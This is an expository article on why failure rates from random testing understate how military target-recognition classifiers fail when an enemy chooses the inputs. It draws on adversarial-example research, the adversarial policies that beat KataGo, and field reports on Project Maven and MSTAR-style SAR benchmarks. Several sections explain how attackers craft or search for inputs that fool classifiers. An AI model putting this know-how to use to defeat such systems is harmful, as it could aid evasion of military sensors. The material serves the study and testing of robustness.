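# Average-case and worst-case reliability of military classifiers when an enemy chooses the inputs

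## What does a failure rate from random test inputs measure?

A military classifier is a program that assigns an object in sensor data, such as a radar image or a frame of drone video, to a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces use classifiers for automatic target recognition (ATR), which means finding and identifying military targets in sensor data. Before a classifier is fielded, testers usually estimate its failure rate by running it on randomly drawn inputs and counting the errors. This gives an average over the conditions in the sample. An enemy has a strong incentive to find and present inputs on which the classifier fails, so the failure rate in war can be far higher than in the test, even if the testers did their work properly.

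ATR usually has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reviews the field for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed image by combining echoes received along the sensor's path. A detection stage locates possible targets in a large SAR image, and a classification stage then names each one. Video systems have similar parts. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches a drone's video for people and vehicles, then locates, classifies and tracks them. The word "classifier" covers programs for either stage.

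Such a program can make two basic errors. In a miss, it fails to report a real target. In a false alarm, it reports a target where there is none. (Calling a tank a truck is a miss for the class "tank" and a false alarm for the class "truck".) *CT-CFAR* (2025), a paper on a radar detector, gives the usual ratios. The detection probability is the share of targets that the program finds, and the false-alarm probability is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets. A more sensitive setting raises both, because the program finds more tanks but also reports more tractors as targets. An enemy can exploit either error, by hiding a tank or by drawing fire onto a dummy.

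A single accuracy figure merges the two, which can be misleading. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which makes it 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

### The rate and its upper limit

Write x for an input, y for its true class and f(x) for the classifier's answer. Let P be the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs, together with their true classes, turn up. The random-sample failure rate is then

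p = the probability that f(x) ≠ y when (x, y) comes from P.

The failure rate p is the expected value, under the input distribution P, of a quantity that equals 1 where the classifier f errs and 0 where it does not. It therefore depends on both P and f. The same program has one p in a desert in June and another in a wet forest in November, and p is undefined until P is specified.

Nobody can write P down for a battlefield, so testers work from a sample. The Department of Defense guidebook describes the common practice of keeping 10 to 30 percent of the available data out of training and measuring performance on it afterwards. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of such systems, accordingly defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers "over a specific dataset".

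Suppose the test goes perfectly, with n independent inputs and no errors. This does not establish that p is zero. If the true rate is p, a clean run of n trials has probability (1 − p)^n, and the usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%. With any higher rate, fewer than one test in twenty would have come out clean. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

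upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 this comes to 0.0998%, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut doctors call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" Equipment testers use the same arithmetic. According to the documentation for the Python library *reliability*, 2,995 items must pass without a failure to demonstrate 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence.

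### One input in ten thousand

Now suppose the classifier fails every time on certain inputs, perhaps images of a tank parked at a particular angle beside a particular kind of metal roof, and that these inputs together have probability 1 in 10,000 under P. The probability that a test of 3,000 random inputs includes none of them is 0.9999^3000, or about 74%. When that happens, the testers see no failures and correctly report a failure rate below 0.1%. The true rate is 0.01%.

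An enemy who can present a misclassified input at will causes a failure every time. The testers assumed that inputs in use would come from the test distribution P, which is false once the enemy picks them, even though the sampling and arithmetic were correct.

A larger sample does not close this gap. For each test size, the table gives the upper limit on the failure rate that can be inferred from a test with no failures, and the chance that the test misses a given weakness.

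| Random trials | Upper limit on p if all are clean (95%) | Chance of missing failures with probability 1 in 10,000 | Chance of missing failures with probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5% | 97% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | practically 0 | 74% |

With 300,000 trials the testers will almost certainly find the tank beside the metal roof, and can repair the fault. But a weakness a hundred times rarer now slips through with the same 74% probability, and an enemy who holds an input of that kind succeeds just as surely as before. The extra trials buy a sharper estimate of p. They put no ceiling on what happens when somebody else chooses the input, because rarity under P and difficulty for the enemy are different quantities. (Why failing inputs are often easy to find is a separate matter, to do with how classifiers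 divide up the space of possible inputs.)

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured the difference on a program that keeps a simulated humanoid robot on its feet. In the median case, the robot fell once in about 110,000 runs from random starting poses. A tester could make 300,000 such runs, more than the program had needed in training, and still have about a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall. The researchers then trained a second program on the falls of earlier, weaker versions to predict which poses were dangerous. When they used its predictions to choose among poses from the same distribution, with the original program still in control, the robot fell after 33 runs in the median case. A balancing robot is very different from a target classifier, and a real enemy may have no early versions to learn from.

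### The assumptions, and which of them an enemy breaks

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rest on eight assumptions. Two apply here: that testers can specify the inputs when they design the test, and that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. Their analysis covers AI agents, which strain these assumptions by the way they work, and excludes conventional classifiers. When a classifier faces an enemy, the enemy strains them by choosing the inputs. Random-sample testing depends on three conditions.

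**The inputs must be drawn independently.** Testers can violate this condition themselves, for example by counting a thousand frames from one drone pass as a thousand trials. An enemy can violate it by repeating an input that the classifier gets wrong. In *A Research Agenda*, Goodfellow (2019) describes a classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who can present 10,000 inputs. The attacker tries ordinary inputs until one fails, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then presents that input for the rest of the run. The error rate over the whole run is 99.51%. Keeping it to 5% would require an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000, and a longer run would require an even lower one.

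The failure rate from a random test applies in the field only if inputs turn up there with the same probabilities as in the test. Weather, a new theater or a new model of truck can break this assumption by accident. An enemy breaks it on purpose, by making the inputs that cause failures more common. The Department of Defense guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of drift, the loss of performance as conditions change, and advises monitoring for drift by comparing recent inputs with the test data. Such monitoring works when the change is slow and provides many examples, but it helps much less against an enemy who saves an input that causes a failure until the one time it matters.

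**Inputs that do not respond to the classifier.** P must stay the same whichever classifier the defender fields. This assumption is the least visible of the three and probably the most important for security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues explain it through the order of moves. If the attacker settles on a method first, without reference to the defender's classifier, the method defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the attacker moves second and fits the inputs to the classifier, there is no fixed distribution to sample, because each repair to the classifier changes the inputs that come next.

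An enemy who can choose any input and knows one that causes a failure breaks all three. A low p does offer some protection against enemies who lack that freedom or knowledge. In the example above, someone who could only try ordinary inputs at random would need 10,000 attempts on average to find a failure, which is infeasible if each attempt means driving a real tank in front of a real missile. Goodfellow makes the same point about a face-recognition system at a guarded gate, where each failed attempt may end in arrest. He adds that the protection mostly disappears if the attacker can buy a copy of the system and search at home, or build a similar system that fails on the same inputs. How much a low p protects against an enemy therefore depends on what the enemy loses with each failed attempt, which no test on random inputs measures.

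### Why sorting the tests by condition is not enough

Careful testers divide the conditions into strata, for example by range, viewing angle, weather and type of vehicle, and give each stratum its share of the trials. This is better than drawing from one large pool because failures cluster. When Seif and colleagues mapped the missing and incorrect detections in their drone video, most lay near the edges of the frame, a pattern that an overall score hides.

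But the tester chooses the strata and their weights. If a classifier fails on 15% of inputs in one of 30 equally weighted strata and never fails in the others, its overall failure rate is 0.5%. An enemy who always operates in the bad stratum gets a failure rate of 15%, so the defender ought to look at the worst stratum as well as the average. The bound for each stratum is weaker than the bound for the overall rate, because 3,000 trials spread over 30 strata leave 100 for each, and 100 trials without a failure support only a rate below about 3%. The tester also chooses the distribution of inputs within each stratum. The enemy does not have to present a typical tank at long range in haze. It can pick an arrangement of tank, netting and background that the classifier gets wrong, which raises the failure rate from 15% to 100%.

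Equivalence partitioning, a related software testing technique, has the same limit. As Richard and colleagues describe it, testers pick one representative from each class of inputs that they expect to produce the same kind of behavior. This can miss a member of the class that behaves differently, which is the input an enemy looks for.

Official practice partly reflects this. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that uses pre-existing scenarios, represents operations and includes examples unlike the training data. This widens the mix of inputs, but the testers still choose that mix beforehand. The manual's rules for live-fire testing separately call for evasion, the deliberate deception of the system, and no amount of representative data would substitute for that.

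### The worst-case failure rate

In the second kind of measurement there is an attacker, who chooses or alters what reaches the classifier, and a defender, who fields it. For each input x, let A(x) be the set of inputs into which the attacker can turn it, including x itself. The worst-case failure rate is

w = the probability, when (x, y) comes from P, that some x′ in A(x) gives f(x′) ≠ y.

The changes in A(x) don't alter the true class, so a tank under a net still counts as a tank. If the attacker can't change anything, A(x) contains only x, and w equals p. As A(x) grows, w can rise but not fall, and p doesn't limit how high it can go. A classifier with p = 0.01% may have w = 0.01% or w = 100%, depending on how many ordinary scenes the attacker can change into one that the classifier gets wrong.

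Under this definition, the starting scene is still drawn at random from P. Goodfellow therefore objects that the error rate researchers usually report under attack is "not truly worst case". If the attacker can also choose the starting scene, there is no longer an average over P. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the rate is then 100% if the attacker can reach even one input that fails, and 0 otherwise. The definition with random starting scenes fits a battalion that must hide the tanks it has on the ground it holds, since it did not entirely choose those scenes. The definition with chosen scenes fits a workshop building decoys, which can start from anything it likes.

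Researchers sometimes use an average to estimate the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of work on robustness testing, lists "average robustness approximates worst-case safety" among eight assumptions that the literature relies on without validating. It cites a result by Dai and colleagues in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing even as the averages improved. The Department of Defense guidebook has test planners ask whether their plans can accurately characterize the difference between average and worst-case behavior.

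Estimating w requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Gilmer and colleagues break this into questions. Does any error suffice, or must the classifier report one particular wrong class? Does the attacker have the program itself (a white-box attack) or no inside knowledge of it (a black-box attack)? What can the attacker change, and who picks the starting point? Who moves first, and do the two sides play more than once? The last questions lead towards treating reliability as the value of a game. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered by optimization so that the classifier errs. It need not look odd, and it need not be close to an ordinary input.

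The value of w depends on the limits set on the attacker. With no limits, w is 100% for every classifier, because none can recognize a tank inside a closed concrete shed. If the attacker can make only changes too small to matter, w falls back to p. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask for threat models that start from what real attackers want and in which neither side has a practical move that always wins.

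## Why can a classifier that almost never fails at random be easy to make fail?

An image classifier takes in thousands of numbers. Changes too small to matter individually can alter its answer if they all push it in the same direction. Random changes hardly ever line up like that, but an attacker can choose ones that do.

### Ten thousand small pushes

Suppose a classifier scores a radar image of 100 by 100 pixels by multiplying each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding up the results. A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "truck". The image of a certain tank scores 500e, where e is a small amount of brightness.

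Suppose first that the changes are random, so each pixel goes up or down by e, independently and with equal probability. Most of the shifts cancel, and the total shift in the score has a standard deviation of e × √10,000 = 100e. The margin of 500e is five standard deviations, so random changes flip the decision about 3 times in 10 million. A tester who ran 300,000 noisy copies of the image would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no failure.

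An attacker who knows the weights lowers every pixel with weight +1 by e and raises every pixel with weight −1 by e. The changes no longer cancel, so the score drops by 10,000e. This is twenty times the margin, which means changes of e/20 per pixel would have been enough.

With n inputs instead of 10,000, random changes shift the score by about e√n and chosen changes shift it by en. The attacker's advantage is therefore √n, which is 100 for the radar image and 388 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 numbers. This is the largest advantage an attacker can have against a linear classifier, and it requires weights of equal size. A classifier that put all its weight on one pixel would give the attacker no advantage, but it would classify poorly.

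The attacker does not need to know the weights well. If it guesses the sign of the weight correctly for 55% of the pixels and changes every pixel by the full e, 5,500 changes help the attack and 4,500 work against it. The net shift is 1,000e, still double the margin. This is one reason to expect transfer, in which an attack designed on one classifier succeeds against another. The signs of the two classifiers' weights need to match only slightly more often than chance.

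### When the attacker controls only some directions

Few enemies can adjust every pixel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much partial control helps an enemy. They measure a change by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the inputs. In the example, the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary has length 5e. A change in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long to reach it, where d is the number of inputs, so around 500e.

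Semi-random noise lies between random noise and a worst-case attack. Out of d directions, m are selected at random, and the attacker makes the best change within them. The change needed to cause an error is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one possible using all d directions. An attacker who controls only 1% of the directions therefore needs a change about ten times as long as an attacker who controls them all. For m of 250 or more the estimate is tight, with correction factors between about 0.8 and 1.3 in the plotted case.

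Suppose the tank covers 100 of the 10,000 pixels and the enemy can alter only those. The enemy now has to change each one by 5e, for a total length of 50e, which is ten times the length needed when every pixel could be altered, as predicted. A rule that no pixel may change by more than e would stop this attack, but a physical object need not obey such a rule, since a metal plate or a sheet of absorbing material can change a radar return a great deal. The tank's pixels are also not a random selection, because a good classifier presumably gives them more weight than the surrounding grass, and that would make the enemy's job easier than the formula suggests.

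### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry gives a way to infer how close an error lies from the failure rate in noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise to an image, meaning an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ for every input. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the decision boundary is flat,

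distance to the nearest error = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many inputs there are. The length of the whole noise vector, by contrast, grows as σ√n. At 150,528 inputs it is about 388σ.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise vector, as a multiple of that distance |
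|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 167 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 126 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.8σ | 82 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 6.0σ | 65 |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls ten-million-fold, while the distance to the nearest error grows only from 2.3σ to 6σ. Even if that improvement took a defender years, the attacker would need a change less than three times as large. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 noisy copies can put the error rate below 0.1%. If the boundary is flat, this shows only that the nearest error is at least about 3.1σ away.

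Trained networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the flat-boundary prediction still held for them. For classifiers of small pictures (the CIFAR-10 collection) and of larger photographs (ImageNet), they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of an image, and then searched for the nearest error by following the slope of the network's output. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction, but a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples had its errors further away than predicted. The same kind of training made a network for handwritten digits more resistant to small chosen changes but not to noise, so the predicted link between the two did not hold for that network.

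The prediction can also be far off for a single image. The classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula put the nearest error at a distance of 0.246. The search found a "miniature poodle" error at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, it found an "indri" (a lemur) error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### What survives when the boundary curves

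The square-root rules of Fawzi and colleagues hold for a curved boundary if it bends gently enough. Suppose an image has d inputs and the attacker controls m directions. The largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side must then have a radius at least 5d/m times the distance from the image to the boundary, multiplied by a correction factor that is near 1 for large m and grows steeply for small m. For an attacker with 1% of the directions on 10,000 inputs, a guarantee that holds with 80% probability requires a radius about 760 times the distance. For purely random noise, where m is 1, the same guarantee requires a radius more than 50 million times the distance, so the theorem covers only boundaries that are almost perfectly flat. The deep networks they tested still matched the estimates closely, which suggests that the boundaries near real images bend only gently.

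By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a share μ of the noisy copies fail, with μ under one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error boundary. A flat boundary gives exactly that distance, so it is the defender's best case for a given error rate in noise.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies and does not guarantee anything about the clean image they came from. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly those images more than about 390σ from the clean one. In 150,528 dimensions, about 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, and a typical noisy copy is within 2σ of an error, but the clean image is about 390σ from the nearest error. Real networks evidently do not behave this way, though the evidence is experimental rather than a proof. The noisy case may be the relevant one for a military sensor anyway, because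 every image arrives with noise in it, although the speckle in radar images is not simple Gaussian noise.

### Finding failures without changing any input

In the examples so far, the attacker altered a given image. Experiments by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues show the same gap between average-case and worst-case reliability when the attacker can only choose among ordinary inputs. One experiment used the simulated humanoid robot. The other used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and the attacker chose among track shapes. In each setting they attacked five programs, evaluating each one separately.

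| | Random runs per failure: median (range) | Runs with the learned search: median (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |

Such a search is hard to build because a good program produces almost no failures to learn from. At its final failure rate, the humanoid program would fall only about three times in as many runs as its whole training took, so the failure predictor had to learn from earlier, weaker versions of the program. The predictor uses the starting pose and the stage of training to estimate the probability of a fall. The search draws a batch of poses, runs the robot only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the robot falls.

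The search works even if the predicted probabilities are far too high, because it uses only their ranking. If an early version of the program falls a thousand times as often as the final one but from the same sort of pose, the ranking carries over. The method relies on this similarity, so it fails if the final program has new kinds of weaknesses. A cruder search, which replayed the starting poses that had led to falls in training, needed a median of 10,000 runs. For one of the five humanoid programs it found nothing, presumably because that program had learned to cope with those poses.

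In the median case, a random search took 77 hours of computing time on average to find one fall. The learned search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate the ordinary failure rate p with fewer runs, through importance sampling. The tester draws risky poses more often than they occur under the input distribution, then gives falls from those poses less weight. If a pose is drawn 1,000 times as often as it occurs under the input distribution, a fall from it counts as a thousandth of a fall. On average, this weighting exactly cancels the distortion. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the predictor never excludes a pose from which the robot can fall. For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 15,000 runs this way and 510,000 by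 plain sampling.

That is a large saving, but the result is still the failure rate on random samples. To an enemy, a failure counts in full, however rarely its input would occur by chance. The 33 runs are closer to what an enemy would care about, but they probably make the robot look more reliable than it is, because the search only tried inputs from the program's training distribution.

### The same gap in Go

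Go programs are a useful check on whether these failures are just due to mediocre classifiers, because on average they play far better than people. KataGo is the strongest freely available one. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, the Korean reporter 천 (2026) described the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, won in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

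Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts can use the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also works on other strong Go programs.

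Defenders have since tried to close the hole. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and broke each of them:

- KataGo's developer added hand-made positions of the ring type to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker. After more training, at 8% of the computing cost of the defense, the attacker won 92% of games again.
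- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defense produced a version that lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on. A fresh attacker with under 5% of its training computing won 81% of games, although this fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions per move. A different attacker still won 42% at a much deeper search.
- A version built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

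Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but attackers who trained against the finished defense could still beat it. Gilmer and colleagues had warned about attackers who move after the defender. Go differs from target recognition in many ways, and an opponent who can respond a hundred times in a game has chances that a parked tank does not. Still, the result shows that high average skill does not by itself bring worst-case reliability.

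### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Some theorists have claimed that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high dimensions. Their argument rests on concentration of measure. As *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes it, dividing a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of reasonable size leaves most points with a close neighbor in a different part.

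All possible pictures with n brightness values between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube. If a region fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube further than ε from that region is at most e^(−πε²), whatever the region's shape. If a classifier labels less than half of the cube "tank", the rest fills more than half, so almost every point in the cube is close to a picture that the classifier would not call a tank.

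That covers points spread evenly over the cube. To get from there to tank images, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) brings in U, the highest value that the probability density of the class reaches anywhere. In the corrected form that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give, an image of the class is either misclassified already or within ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

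1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For 10,000 pixels and a typical change of 1% of the brightness range per pixel, ε equals 1. If U is also 1, the bound is 99.3%. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) similarly shows that, in a space that concentrates in this way, no classifier with a constant error rate, even 1 in 100, can withstand small chosen changes.

The bound is weak because U is enormous for real images. A value of 1 would mean that tank images spread evenly over the whole cube, and a typical one would look like television static. Real images crowd into a tiny part of the cube, where their density is very high. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that, for color photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, a box around all the images of an average class had a volume of about e^(−2,460). This makes U at least e^(2,460), which puts the bound so far below zero that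 it is useless.

A robust classifier also requires this kind of crowding. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that one can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into a very small volume. Real images appear to meet this condition, but the classes must also lie far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration in actual datasets and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

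Human vision also suggests that natural images do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem covers every way of dividing up the cube, including a person's, yet people do not mistake a tank for a truck because each pixel has changed by 1%. People may have such blind spots that nobody has found, since it is hard to run an optimizer on a human observer, but this seems less likely. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) offers some support from an artificial visual task where the true boundary between the classes was known. The network's ordinary mistakes lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard, while adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to pictures of the kind the task could produce cut adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were also on hard cases.

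The proof does not carry over to real images, but the vulnerability it was meant to explain does grow with the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three collections of images (two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures), each at four resolutions, with and without defenses. When the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of images fell about 6-fold in one collection and more than 20-fold in another. The number of pixels rose 39-fold, so the mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the total length of the change had stayed the same. The total length must therefore have grown somewhat, which helps the defender, but not enough to keep the change per pixel from shrinking. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of images or the design of the networks,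 and better engineering could fix only the latter.

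## What lies between a change of weather and a deliberate attack?

Snow can make a classifier fail, and so can an enemy with a copy of the program and time to search for errors. Many cases lie in between, where people choose the inputs but know less about the classifier. It helps to order them by who or what selects the inputs and how much the selection depends on the classifier. How strange an input looks is a poor guide, because the same snowy field can be natural or part of an attack, depending on whether the enemy waited for snow because it knew the classifier fails in it.

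| Step | Who or what selects the inputs | What the selection depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural change | Weather, season, terrain, the defender's own flight path | Nothing about the classifier | Snow, or a steeper view |
| Ordinary concealment | An enemy hiding from observers in general | What people can see | A truck parked under trees |
| Measures against machine vision | An enemy who expects image-recognition software | What such software tends to get wrong | Tires on a bomber's wings |
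| Tuning by trial | An enemy who can watch one system succeed or fail | That system's past answers | Netting rearranged until drones fly past |
| Full optimization | An enemy with the program or a close copy | The program's output for any input | A pattern computed to change the answer |

A change of weather, a deliberate attack and the cases between them all produce a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs in use are distributed differently from those in testing. Natural change and ordinary concealment produce the same inputs whichever classifier the defender fields, so testers could in principle sample them. Measures against machine vision exploit what classifiers have in common, so replacing one network with a similar one may not help. When an enemy tunes inputs by trial or fully optimizes them, the inputs depend on the particular classifier and change when the defender changes it.

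The table does not rank the steps by damage. A change of scenery can do more harm than a clumsy attack.

### An Air Force test and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under ideal conditions, when its data showed a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

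The 90% in the headline is the confidence the program assigned to its own answers, most of which were wrong, and not an earlier test result. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change caused the drop. Simpson blamed the training data, and no enemy was involved. A defender might hope to detect such a shift from a fall in the program's confidence, but here the confidence evidently did not fall.

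Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to use AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, ran into the same problem on a larger scale. Its developers trained the early versions mostly on drone footage from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine the programs failed to recognize tanks, could not tell whether a tank had lost its turret, and failed again in snow.

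York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, gives figures that the Kyiv Independent took from Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Manson works for Bloomberg, so the two accounts may well share a source. Neither describes the test images or gives a false-alarm rate, and a detection figure is hard to interpret without that rate. A drop of roughly this size is credible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

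The US team in Europe made a conventional repair. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain the programs. She told The Wire China that detection scores, which had fallen to 10 to 30%, then began to recover, though it took time. Retraining works against snow because snow doesn't change in response to it.

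### How MSTAR separated standard from extended conditions

Both cases changed several things at once. Radar researchers have long tried to vary conditions separately, starting with MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a US military research program of the 1990s. Its public collection of SAR images of ten military vehicles became the field's standard benchmark.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the standard operating conditions for testing a classifier. Researchers train it on images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. The test images are new, but almost everything else about them matches the training images.

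The extended operating conditions were meant to reflect a battlefield. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists larger changes in viewing geometry, moving parts in different positions, different equipment on the vehicle, differences between vehicles of one type, and objects that partly hide the target. It also explains that methods comparing new images with stored measurements work only in conditions those measurements cover. MSTAR's designers preferred to use a model of the vehicle to predict how it would look in new conditions. Most later researchers instead trained networks on measured images, which brings back the same limitation.

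In the most common extended test, classifiers train on three vehicle types at 17 degrees and must recognize the same three from steeper angles. The methods that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45 degrees, where the best method scored 91.72%. But the survey counted more than 33 kinds of extended test in the literature, and researchers know all the test images in advance. The MSTAR program itself had paid for regular independent evaluations, and *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes their methods. Even in those evaluations, the evaluators chose the conditions without any input from an enemy.

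A newer Chinese collection shows which natural changes reduce accuracy most. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and changed one condition at a time between training and test. The table gives the share of vehicles classified correctly by ConvNeXt, a network designed for photographs, and SARATR-X, a network first trained on a large collection of radar images.

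| What differs between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radio waves) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Direction of view: trained on a 60° sector, tested on the rest | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Scene: trained on sandstone and bare soil, tested in city, factory and woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |

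The networks still worked on a different radar band but not in a different place. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested one likely reason by blanking out parts of the images. A ConvNeXt network trained on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognize the patch of ground on which each vehicle stood. On ATRNet-STAR, a network trained on full images scored 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had lowered accuracy there.

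Shaya also varied the depression angles while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

In a further experiment, most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. The network mistook most of these vehicles for types it had seen at that angle. An army could realistically face this situation, because it can photograph its own trucks from every side but may have only a few pictures of an enemy's missile launcher. An enemy who keeps a vehicle out of sight makes this error more likely, even without knowing anything about the classifier.

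### Trees, tires and repeated attempts

A driver who parks under trees is hiding from any observer, as drivers did before classifiers existed. The woodland images in ATRNet-STAR suggest how this affects radar recognition, although nobody was trying to hide those vehicles. Trees block some of the radar signal and add echoes of their own. Seven of the ten methods that Liu and colleagues tested scored below 7% on the woodland images after training on open ground. Shaya's ConvNeXt network reached 20%, so part of the failure comes from how the networks were trained.

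Testers can imitate concealment by covering 10 to 50% of the target, as some MSTAR experiments do, but the result depends on who decides what to cover. With the same net, an enemy who knows the classifier could do far more harm than a soldier who covers whatever a human observer would notice, because the enemy covers the parts that determine the classifier's answer.

The tires on Russian bombers are a measure against machine vision in general. In 2023 Russia began laying car tires on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2 air base, after Ukrainian drones had attacked it. At around that time Ukraine was using missiles with infrared seekers, which compare what they see with stored images of the target. (Russia is the attacker here, because it alters what the classifier sees, even though its own bombers are under fire.)

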